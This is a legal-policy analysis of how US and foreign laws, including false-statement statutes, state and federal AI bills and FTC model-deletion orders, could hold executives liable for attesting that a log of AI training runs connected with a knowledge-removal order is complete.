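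According to Rantanen (2011), Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent treated the doctrine's use in this civil patent case as new. That matters less for section 1001, because the majority took the doctrine from criminal law, where federal courts already accepted it widely. The doctrine would help a prosecutor prove that the officer knew a run was missing, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the officer acted willfully.

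An officer looks wilfully blind if an engineer warns that one team has probably retrained the model since the removal, and the officer, who must certify the filing, tells the engineer not to send details until it has gone in. The same is true of an officer who orders a search of the run register, the company's internal list of training runs, while believing that the team doesn't use it, which would be close to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer. But an officer who is busy, trusts the staff and never thinks to ask is at most careless, and section 1001 does not punish carelessness.

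### Perjury and falsified records

A regulator could require the officer to sign under penalty of perjury. Perjury once required an oath before an authorized person, but under 28 U.S.C. 1746 a signed and dated written declaration can have the same force. In the prescribed wording, the signer declares "under penalty of perjury" that the text above is "true and correct" (FindLaw, *28 U.S.C. § 1746*). Prosecutors can charge a false declaration of this kind as perjury, according to archived guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice (*1759. Perjury Cases*).

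A declaration under penalty of perjury gives only limited extra protection against omitted runs. The maximum prison term under the general perjury statute is five years, the same as for most violations of section 1001, and Bronston's literal-truth defence applies in full. The declaration also covers only what is on the page. An officer could truthfully declare that a list of 12 real runs is "true and correct" even if other runs were left out, so the text above the declaration has to say that the list is complete.

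Falsifying records carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, four times the maximum under section 1001. Sarbanes-Oxley created this offence too, as 18 U.S.C. 1519. It applies to anyone who knowingly conceals, falsifies or makes a false entry in a record or document, intending to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of a federal matter. Its text does not mention materiality, and it does not require a trick or scheme.

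Saffarinia argued that section 1519 applies only to formal proceedings, not to officials' routine review of a form. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because Congress had meant to remove such distinctions. On that reading, a developer that falsified a log to influence an agency's routine check of a removal could violate section 1519 even if nobody had opened an investigation. The offence could also cover someone who deletes an entry from the run register before the officer sees it.

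Critics think these offences give prosecutors too much power. The Cato Institute's *Saffarinia v. United States* reports that the government considered dropping the section 1519 charges if Saffarinia pleaded guilty under section 1001, which would probably have meant a recommended sentence of no more than six months. He refused and went to trial. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg worried that section 1001 lets officials "manufacture crimes", according to SC Lawyer's *1001 is the Loneliest Number* (2020). That worry applies most when investigators surprise someone with questions, and less when an executive has weeks to read an attestation and take legal advice, although the threat of a 20-year charge could still push an innocent signer to plead guilty.

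### Four wordings and the three missing runs

The table shows how section 1001 would apply to the three missing runs if a federal agency had ordered the developer to list every run and the officer signed one of four statements about the log of 12 runs.

| Wording | Run A: failed removal attempt, known to the officer | Run B: restored some knowledge, known only to a team lead | Run C: a contractor's run, unknown to management |
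|---|---|---|---|
| "These runs were performed" | Literally true. A prosecutor would have to argue concealment or falsity in context. | Literally true. No case against the officer. | Literally true. No case against the officer. |
| "These are all the material runs" | Untrue if run A was material. A crime only if the officer understood that it was. | Untrue. No crime by the officer without wilful blindness. | Untrue if run C was material. No crime by the officer. |
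| "These are all the runs, to my knowledge" | Untrue, and the officer knows it. The clearest case. | True, unless the officer was wilfully blind. | True. |
| "These are all the runs, after reasonable inquiry" | Untrue, and the officer knows it. | The list is incomplete, but the officer didn't know. A crime if the officer knew there had been no reasonable inquiry. | The list is incomplete. No crime if the inquiry was genuine. |

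An officer who knows about run A isn't entirely safe attesting that "these runs were performed". The order created a specific duty to disclose the run, so a concealment charge is possible. If the officer had staff move run A to another project to keep it out of the log, that could well be a scheme. If the officer merely left it out, the prosecutor would probably turn to the cookie argument or to section 1519.

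Limiting the attestation to "material" runs seems to do more harm than good. Section 1001 already requires the falsehood to be material, so adding the word gives the defence a second argument about materiality. The officer could say that a failed attempt didn't matter because it left nothing in the released model. The regulator might well disagree, since a failure suggests that the knowledge is hard to remove and that the successful method needs closer testing. But with "material" in the text, the officer only has to raise a reasonable doubt by arguing that they honestly thought the run unimportant. If the attestation says "all runs", the officer doesn't have to judge which runs matter, and materiality depends on whether the omission could influence the regulator's decision.

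The meaning of "run" could be disputed, as the meaning of "business" was in Safavian's case. Safavian had told officials that Abramoff had no business with the GSA. His defence was that people in government contracting use "business" to mean an actual contract, which Abramoff never got. The trial judge excluded an expert who would have supported this, because jurors knew what "business" meant. The D.C. Circuit held that this was a mistake, because the question was what Safavian had meant. An officer could likewise call engineers to testify that people in the field don't count an abandoned attempt as a run, or that they count a job that crashed and resumed as one run. The best protection is for the order to define "run" and for the attestation to repeat the definition, which would make it hard for the officer to claim to have meant something else.

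"To my knowledge" protects an officer who never asked anyone about run B. "After reasonable inquiry" adds a claim about the officer's own conduct, and officers know whether they made inquiries. If the officer asked nobody, a prosecutor can prove that the attestation contains a lie without showing that the officer had heard of run B. Under either wording, a team lead who hid run B in a sub-certificate could face charges even if the officer was innocent, because 18 U.S.C. 2 makes a person who willfully causes someone else to do something criminal punishable as if they had done it themselves.

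"Reasonable" is still vague, and lawyers could disagree about whether an email to department heads is enough. A regulator could instead list the steps: search the job-scheduling records, get a signed answer from every team with access to the model, and compare the log with the bills for computing power. The officer would attest without qualification that they took each step, and to the best of their knowledge that the list of runs is complete. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley has the same structure, with a knowledge qualifier on the contents of the report and none on the controls.

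Dropping the knowledge qualifier from the list would achieve little in a criminal case. The unqualified statement "these are all the runs" would be false because it leaves out runs B and C, but section 1001 would still require proof that the officer knew it was false. Dropping the qualifier would matter more if the statute also imposed civil penalties regardless of fault. Careful officers might then refuse to sign, because they would be guaranteeing something they could not check.

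None of the four wordings makes the officer criminally liable for run C if the inquiry was genuine. To deter such omissions, a regulator would need a civil penalty for carelessness, like the one Kolt and colleagues propose, or a rule requiring contractors to file their own logs.

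## Which AI laws already punish false statements or require a signature?

Several AI laws punish companies for false statements, and a few privacy and online-safety rules hold a named executive responsible for what the company tells its regulator. None of them requires an executive to attest to a list of training runs. California's SB 1047 was the clearest attempt to require personal certification at AI developers. For part of 2024, the bill's text would have required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

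### SB 1047 and its certificates

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million and was meant to prevent severe harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would have sent their filings to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

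The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, provided for two certificates. The main one was an annual certification that the developer complied with the bill, which the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer had to sign. The official summary's awkward phrase "an annual certification under penalty of perjury of compliance" suggests that the drafters added the threat of perjury to an existing requirement.

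The other certificate was for developers that wanted an exemption from most of the bill's duties. A developer could claim the exemption before training began if it could give reasonable assurance that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It then had to certify the basis for that conclusion, again under penalty of perjury.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief financial officer to sign because that officer runs the accounts. The chief technology officer is the natural counterpart for training, and would be a sensible signer for removal documentation too. But the annual certificate attested to compliance with the bill, not to the completeness of the company's records. An officer could have signed it truthfully even if those records left out a dozen fine-tuning jobs, as long as none of the jobs broke the bill's rules.

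The bill also treated a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A similar clause would suit removal documentation, because a developer that discovers a missing run after filing has little reason to report it if the correction is treated as an admission of guilt.

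### Would engineers have gone to jail?

Opponents of the bill emphasized its perjury clause. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison and that this threat would drive developers out of the state. It argued that companies would have to vouch for a model before testing it and foresee every harm anyone might do with it.

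The group borrowed an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball. An attacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. The chatbot's developer could not have known what the email was for, but Ball thought the developer might still face a perjury investigation. The startup accelerator Y Combinator also promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse.

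Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a perjury conviction in California requires that the person wilfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. Wiener replied to the critics that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model's performance. The developer Ball described made no knowing false statement, so it would not have been guilty of perjury. Ordinary engineers would not have signed the annual certificate either. Chamber of Progress also quoted the exemption test without the words "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

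The critics had a stronger argument about investigations. Brookings acknowledges a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause aggressively, and an investigation is expensive and frightening even when no charges follow. The exemption certificate would have made this worse because it concerned a model that did not exist yet, and outsiders can find it hard to tell a dishonest forecast from a mistaken one.

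This objection is much weaker against an attestation that a list of training runs is complete. The runs have already happened, mostly on computers that the company owns or rents. The officer may not know about some of them but doesn't have to predict anything, and a prosecutor can compare the statement with what took place.

### How the perjury clause disappeared

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024. The new version created no criminal liability, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for an advocacy group that supported the bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and renamed the certificates "statements of compliance", which would go to the state's attorney general. An officer would still have to sign, but a false statement would fall under California's existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies.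 Brookings describes this liability as civil.

Brookings thought that this might not make much difference, because prosecutors seldom charge perjury or win convictions for it. Brookings is probably right that few people would have gone to prison, but it may underrate the effect on the person signing, who has to consider the worst case as well as the likely one.

Another amendment from the same day looks more damaging to honest reporting, because it would have limited the bill's civil penalties to violations that caused harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The bill itself would have provided no penalty for a false statement that the attorney general found before anything had gone wrong. That would be a poor rule for removal documentation, because a regulator needs the truth before it lets a model back into service, and an omitted run may do no visible harm for months.

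Calvin also lists civil penalties for auditors who knowingly make material misrepresentations. Anyone who fine-tuned an existing model with less than $10 million of computing power would not count as its developer. The contractor behind run C, which nobody in management knew about, would therefore almost certainly have had no duties of its own under the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. Legislators had removed the perjury clause six weeks earlier, so the veto is weak evidence about whether a governor would accept personal liability for AI executives.

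### What the states enacted instead

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It does not require an executive certificate. It bars frontier developers, those that train models above the same 10^26 threshold, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these larger developers.

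A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption in September 2025, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, because a company that honestly believed it can still be liable if it had no reasonable basis. This is closer to a carelessness standard than anything in section 1001. The law also covers "misleading" statements that are literally true, which the statute in Patrick Thompson's case did not.

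Whether SB 53's ban on false statements would cover a log with missing runs depends on what the developer had to remove. If it was hazardous biological knowledge, the log is arguably a statement about managing catastrophic risk. If it was personal data or copyrighted books, the ban doesn't apply because the log has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The late amendments also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, so whoever carried out run C would have less protection if they reported it.

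New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought most of its wording close to California's. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first missing report or false statement and $3 million for later violations. The Act also requires large developers to file a registration statement listing their names, addresses, significant owners and contacts (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). After notice and a hearing, the state can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to correct false information in the statement. The section doesn't require the company to have known the information was false, and it has no exception for good faith.

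The sums are trivial for a large developer, but the mechanism is useful because the penalty grows until someone corrects the record, and nobody has to prove a lie. Applied to a list of training runs, it would give a company that discovered run C a reason to add it promptly, but it would do little about a run the company never discovers.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. They will not find training runs that a developer left out of its disclosures unless they go deeper than the two lower levels that Brundage and colleagues describe.

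### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would replace much of this. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill is narrower than the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft it comes from. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

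Congress has moved slowly on the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still before Congress on 20 October.

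The bill contains three different rules on what developers tell the government or the public. The table compares them with the state laws.

| Rule | Who is liable | Knowledge standard | Maximum penalty | Does good faith excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: statements about catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | None stated | $1 million per violation | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
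| New York RAISE Act: general provisions | Large frontier developers | Modelled on California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Modelled on California's |
| New York RAISE Act: registration | Large frontier developers | None stated | $1,000 a day until corrected | No exception stated |
| FRONTIER Act: report on each new model | All frontier developers | Knowing | $1 million per violation per day | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
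| FRONTIER Act: report after an outside assessment | Very large frontier developers | None stated | $1 million per violation per day | No exception stated |
| FRONTIER Act: registration | Large frontier developers | None stated | $10,000 a day | No exception stated |

The ban on knowingly inaccurate statements in the report on each new model also covers statements that "convey a false impression" about the required subjects, which would include half-truths. These subjects include the release date, the intended uses and the results of risk assessments, but not training runs. The report must mention any substantial modification, but the House of Representatives bill defines that as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Fine-tuning that leaves the product looking the same might not qualify.

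The rule on the later report is stricter. It applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They must hire a licensed verification organization to assess how well they control catastrophic risk, and report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving each assessment. A "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report is punishable, with no stated requirement to prove that the developer knew about it. Leaving an omission uncorrected for 30 days could cost the developer $30 million.

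As drafted, the bill would require the report to contain the developer's safety framework, the assessor's details and the main findings, but the department could require more by regulation. If it required a list of training runs connected with a removal, the company could face a heavy penalty for leaving one out, even if its executives knew nothing about it. Nothing in the bill suggests that its sponsors intended this, but it is the most direct way to punish an omitted run in any of the US texts.

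### The outsider signs and the insider doesn't

The FRONTIER Act requires several signatures, all from outsiders rather than the developer's executives. The lead partner must certify that the assessment report omits nothing material. The bill also requires a signature from the auditor who checks a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework.

This seems backwards for anything that depends on complete records. The lead partner can see only what the company provides or what the assessment team finds. The bill gives the team a right of access to the company's records, staff and systems, and the partner must describe any material limits on that access. But a partner who has never heard of run B can honestly certify a report that omits it. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the letter that management signs in a financial audit, which confirms, among other things, that it has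 given the auditor all the relevant records.

The knowledge standards are also uneven. The verification organization breaks the law only if it knowingly misrepresents or omits something material, while no such limit applies to the developer's post-assessment report. This is fair to assessors, who aren't liable for what a developer hid from them. It leaves the risk of incomplete information with the company, but not with any particular person.

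Only the section on emergencies provides for prison. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another. A person who willfully violates such an order, or willfully directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. If an order banned further training on the model, an executive who secretly arranged run B could go to prison for the run itself, and leaving the run off a list would be a separate question under section 1001.

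The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including disclosure about a model's training where this relates to catastrophic risk. A state law requiring executives to attest to the runs used to remove bioweapons knowledge would probably be barred. A similar law for personal data probably would not be. States could keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, presumably including their ordinary perjury statutes.

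Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published in October 2026, would also rely on outside evaluators, with fewer checks on them. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits.

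Such an evaluator is unlikely to look for unlisted runs. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Rules that reach a named person

Privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026 brought perjury back into California's technology rules. Businesses must assess the risks of certain uses of personal information, including training systems that make significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and training facial-recognition or emotion-recognition technology. Each year they must send the state's privacy agency a summary and declare it true under penalty of perjury. The first summary, covering 2026 and 2027, is due on 1 April 2028.

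A member of the executive management team must submit the risk-assessment information. That person must be directly responsible for the company's compliance with the risk-assessment rules and know enough about the assessments to provide accurate information. The executive attests that the business carried out the required assessments and declares under penalty of perjury that the information submitted is "true and correct".

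This attestation combines a senior signer, AI training and a perjury clause, much the same elements that opponents of SB 1047 found intolerable. Unlike under SB 1047, the executive certifies something that has already happened. The attestation is a better precedent for removal documentation than SB 1047 was, and it suggests that a regulator can adopt a signature requirement when the statement is limited to facts the company can find out. It is too early to know whether executives will take the attestation seriously.

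The submission gives only the number of risk assessments, the types of activity and the categories of personal information involved. The agency can demand the full assessments, but even those describe a planned use of data, and one assessment could cover any number of training runs. The sentence containing the perjury declaration also doesn't cover completeness, because the claim that the business made every required assessment is in a separate sentence.

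China has used signatures without the threat of perjury. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI. A provider that assessed its own service needed at least three people to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in overall charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of its section on legality. Splitting the signatures this way suits technical records because each signer can answer for the part they understand. For the assessment, staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. The document did not require a history of training runs or set a penalty for signing a false report.

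The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 goes furthest in making a manager responsible for what other people in the company do. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send an online service a notice demanding information and require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. The company commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives information that is false in a material respect. The named manager also commits an offence if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

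Under the UK offence, the manager can be liable without signing the response or knowing that it is false. Under section 1001, by contrast, an officer who never asks questions is usually safe. The UK offence also goes further than the cybersecurity certificates that New York's financial regulator requires from executives, because the manager can go to prison for failing to act.

But the company must still have been at least reckless, so no one is convicted for a purely accidental omission. The Act also covers only certain services, mainly search engines and services that carry users' content. It can cover a chatbot that is part of such a service. Ofcom may ask for information it needs for its online-safety work, which could include facts about how a company retrained a model. But a notice about the removal of trade secrets would be well outside its powers.

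### How close does any of this come to a list of training runs?

None of these rules routinely requires a list of every run. Several of them do require a developer to add up the computing power used in more than one run. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training and the developer's later modifications towards the threshold:

$$C_{\text{original}} + C_{\text{fine-tuning}} + C_{\text{other modifications}} > 10^{26}$$

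If the original run used 9 × 10^25 operations and later runs used another 2 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold and the model is covered, but the developer needs some record of the later runs to know this. Once a model has passed the threshold, further fine-tuning doesn't change whether it is covered. An omitted run also can't be detected from the total, because small runs are lost in rounding.

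The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on each model's training process, including the methods, data, computing power and training time, and to give it to the European Commission on request. The documentation need not list failed attempts or every small job, but the Commission can request further information to check compliance.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to such a request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, that is €150 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A separate rule covers false or incomplete answers to national authorities about other AI systems, and its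 maximum for large companies is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

Of these laws, the AI Act deals most directly with omission, because it lists "incomplete" as a fault. If the Commission asked for every run connected with a removal and the developer listed only 12 of 15, the Commission would not need to argue about half-truths or the duty to disclose. But the fine falls on the company, so an executive who deliberately left out run A would face no penalty under the AI Act itself. The US Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete models, which come from general consumer-protection law, also primarily bind companies.

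The next table shows how differently the rules would treat the three missing runs if each rule applied to the log of 12 and the developer had presented the log as complete.

| Rule | Run A: known to the officer | Run B: known only to a team lead | Run C: a contractor's run, unknown to management |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (company) | Liable | Liable if it was unreasonable to call the log complete, for example because nobody had asked the teams | Probably excused if the company had asked its contractors |
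| FRONTIER Act, report on a new model (company) | Liable | Depends on whether the team lead's knowledge counts as the company's | Not liable |
| FRONTIER Act, report after an assessment (company) | Liable if the run was material | Liable if the run was material | Liable if the run was material |
| EU AI Act (company) | Liable | Liable if negligent | Liable if it supervised the contractor negligently |
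| California privacy regulations (executive) | Perjury, if the declaration covers completeness | No perjury | No perjury |
| UK Online Safety Act (company and named manager) | Both liable | Both liable if the company was at least reckless and the manager had not taken all reasonable steps | Probably neither |

The choice of rule matters most for Run B. A perjury clause doesn't cover it unless the officer suspected something, and company penalties cover it but give no individual a personal reason to ask the team lead. Only the UK approach can make a manager liable for running a company that didn't check. A legislature could combine that approach with an attestation of completeness, so that the manager who must take reasonable steps is also the certifying officer. It would then have to define those steps, and there is no settled practice for training runs.

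## What has happened when companies certified that a model was deleted?

The closest existing practice comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. It has ordered several companies to destroy models they built on improperly obtained data, and some of them had to swear that they had done it. The FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on Facebook users, according to *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a history of the practice by the law firm Mintz. The orders cover deletion of whole models, not unlearning, but the cases show what companies write when an agency asks them to confirm that a model is gone.

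### What Everalbum had to swear

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, had used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology without their express consent. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to destroy all "Affected Work Product", which covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users, including pictures of their faces. A model counted even if Ever photos made up a tiny share of its training data. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked whether the duty also covered models derived from other improperly obtained information. The wording of the definition suggests that it did not.

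Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to destroy the affected models and to delete the face embeddings (strings of numbers that software derives from a picture of a face) of users who had not consented to them. After each step, it had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury.

Everalbum's statement about the models only had to confirm that the company had destroyed them. It didn't have to list the models, explain how the company had looked for them or mention the training runs that produced them. Everalbum had to give details only if it kept something because of another legal duty, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit.

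The order also did not specify who had to sign the sworn statement. The signer had to supply a name, a signature and a title "if applicable", so the company could have chosen an executive rather than an engineer who had searched the servers. The FTC could still check the statement by demanding further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, and by interviewing any employee who agreed to talk.

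### One sentence from Paravision

The order took effect in May 2021, and Everalbum changed its name to Paravision that September. The company had to send the FTC a compliance report a year after the order. Mintz dates this report to January 2022, but Paravision's chief executive, Doug Aley, declared it true under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022.

The report covers deletion in one sentence, which says that Paravision had "timely submitted written statements" confirming that it had deleted "the data required" under all three parts of the deletion clause. The third part concerns only models and algorithms, so the sentence presumably includes them, although "data" is an imprecise term for them in a sworn document. Paravision did not reproduce the earlier statements or give the number of models. It attached more than 30 signed receipts from staff who had received a copy of the order.

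In another passage, which is closer to an attestation about training runs, Paravision declared that the technology it sells "was not trained on any" information collected through Ever. To know this, Aley would have needed the history of every product, including whether any started as a copy of an older model. Some of that history may have been in Canada, where a subsidiary did research and development for the company.

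Paravision's compliance report shows that its chief executive was willing to risk a perjury charge by saying that the company had destroyed algorithms. That is some evidence of deletion, but nothing public indicates that the FTC inspected Paravision's systems, so Mintz goes too far in concluding that the report demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. There may have been little left to inspect, since Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms by the time the settlement became final.

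Outsiders can read the report without filing a freedom-of-information request because a privacy group asked the FTC to publish it (World Privacy Forum, *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*). A regulator could easily publish removal documentation too, so that a former employee who remembers another model could read the company's statement and contradict it.

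### Weight Watchers and Rite Aid

In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million over claims that their weight-loss app had collected children's data without parental consent. They too had 90 days to destroy any affected models and swear that they had done so, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the government had never alleged that they trained a model on the data, and nobody had identified a model to destroy.

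A company in that position may have to swear to a deletion when it had nothing to delete. It would be more informative for the company to state that it had searched and found no such model, but a regulator could judge that statement only by knowing how the company had searched. The clause on models didn't require the companies to describe a search. The order required more detail about customer accounts, because the companies had to describe how they notified parents and state how many accounts were involved.

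The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores, and the FTC alleged that false matches led staff to treat innocent customers as shoplifters. A December 2023 settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models derived from them, and banned it from using the technology for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The FTC also required the chief executive to certify each year that the company was following the order.

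Rite Aid's order, like Sarbanes-Oxley, specifies which officer must provide the certification. The order's ban on using face recognition probably does more to make the deletion credible, because a system running in a shop is hard to hide from the people who work there, and the company has less reason to keep a model it may not use.

### Clarifai's two statements

In 2014 the founder of the AI company Clarifai asked the dating site OkCupid for user data to train Clarifai's face-recognition models. Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, and the FTC said this violated OkCupid's privacy policy. The agency also alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match took extensive steps to conceal the transfer. The FTC opened its investigation after a 2019 New York Times article and had to go to court to make OkCupid turn over information.

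The case ended in March 2026 with the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. Clarifai, which held the models, is not a party to the order, and the FTC did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that any models it had built with the photos were gone too, and that no outside party had received the data. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

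On this account, the certificate to the regulator covered the photos, while the assurance about models went to a member of Congress who had criticized the settlement. That difference could matter in court because section 1001, the general false-statement offence, covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, such as administrative matters and authorized investigations. It probably would not cover an answer to one member's office.

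No outside check of either statement is known. A tester who has a particular photo can sometimes tell whether a model was trained on it, because models tend to behave differently on examples they were trained on. Clarifai had already certified that its copies of the photos were gone when it made its statement about the models, which made a check harder, though OkCupid might still have had some of the originals. A regulator that wants to test a claim of deletion should have someone independent keep a sample of the data until the test is over.

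The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive elsewhere, under licence or through models derived from them. Clarifai had the photos for almost 12 years, long enough for several generations of models to build on one another.

### Zuckerberg's certificates

The FTC's best-known use of personal certification is its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook, which covered compliance in general rather than the deletion of a model. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier order. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the company is following the required privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. The FTC warned that a false certification would expose them to individual civil and criminal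 penalties. In an NPR interview carried by WGBH (2019), James Kohm, the head of the agency's enforcement unit, said that executives could not defend themselves by claiming ignorance.

The personal risk applied only to future conduct, because the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled any claim that Facebook's officers and directors had violated the earlier order before 12 June 2019.

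In May 2023 the FTC began a proceeding to change the order's terms, alleging that the company, by then called Meta, had breached them. Meta sued to stop it on constitutional grounds. In March 2024 a judge refused to pause the proceeding, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Second Bid to Thwart FTC’s Change to Privacy Pact* (2024). An appeals court later revived Meta's lawsuit, and in April 2026 the government was still asking a trial court to let the proceeding go ahead, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports.

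No action over a false certificate by Zuckerberg or a compliance officer appears to have become public, so Kohm's remark about ostriches remains untested. If Meta breached the order while they were certifying its compliance, some of the certificates may have been wrong, but whether anyone could be punished would depend on the exact wording and what the signers knew. There may have been no action because the certificates were accurate, because the FTC doubted that it could prove what the signers knew, or because it preferred to pursue the company.

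### The FTC's retreat from deletion

Companies may not have to swear to many more deletions. On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is viewed as one of "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Meador also said all options remained on the table. They note that the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

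Older orders are also less secure. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC is to review all its existing orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. In December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Its head of consumer protection presented this as reassurance to the AI industry in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026). The speech did not mention model deletion, and Rytr's case concerned fake reviews, so this is only indirect evidence about what will happen to orders like Everalbum's.

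Proskauer's *FTC Focus Calibrating Biden-Era Issues in 2026's 1st Half* describes the broader shift as "less retreat than triage", with the agency choosing its cases and limiting its remedies. Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the FTC still pursues companies that deceive consumers about what their AI products can do. An agency with those priorities would order fewer deletions, but it could well punish a company for lying about one.

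### Why unlearning is harder to swear to

A regulator that considers deletion too extreme could order unlearning instead, which lets the developer keep the model. However, unlearning is much harder for an officer to certify than deletion.

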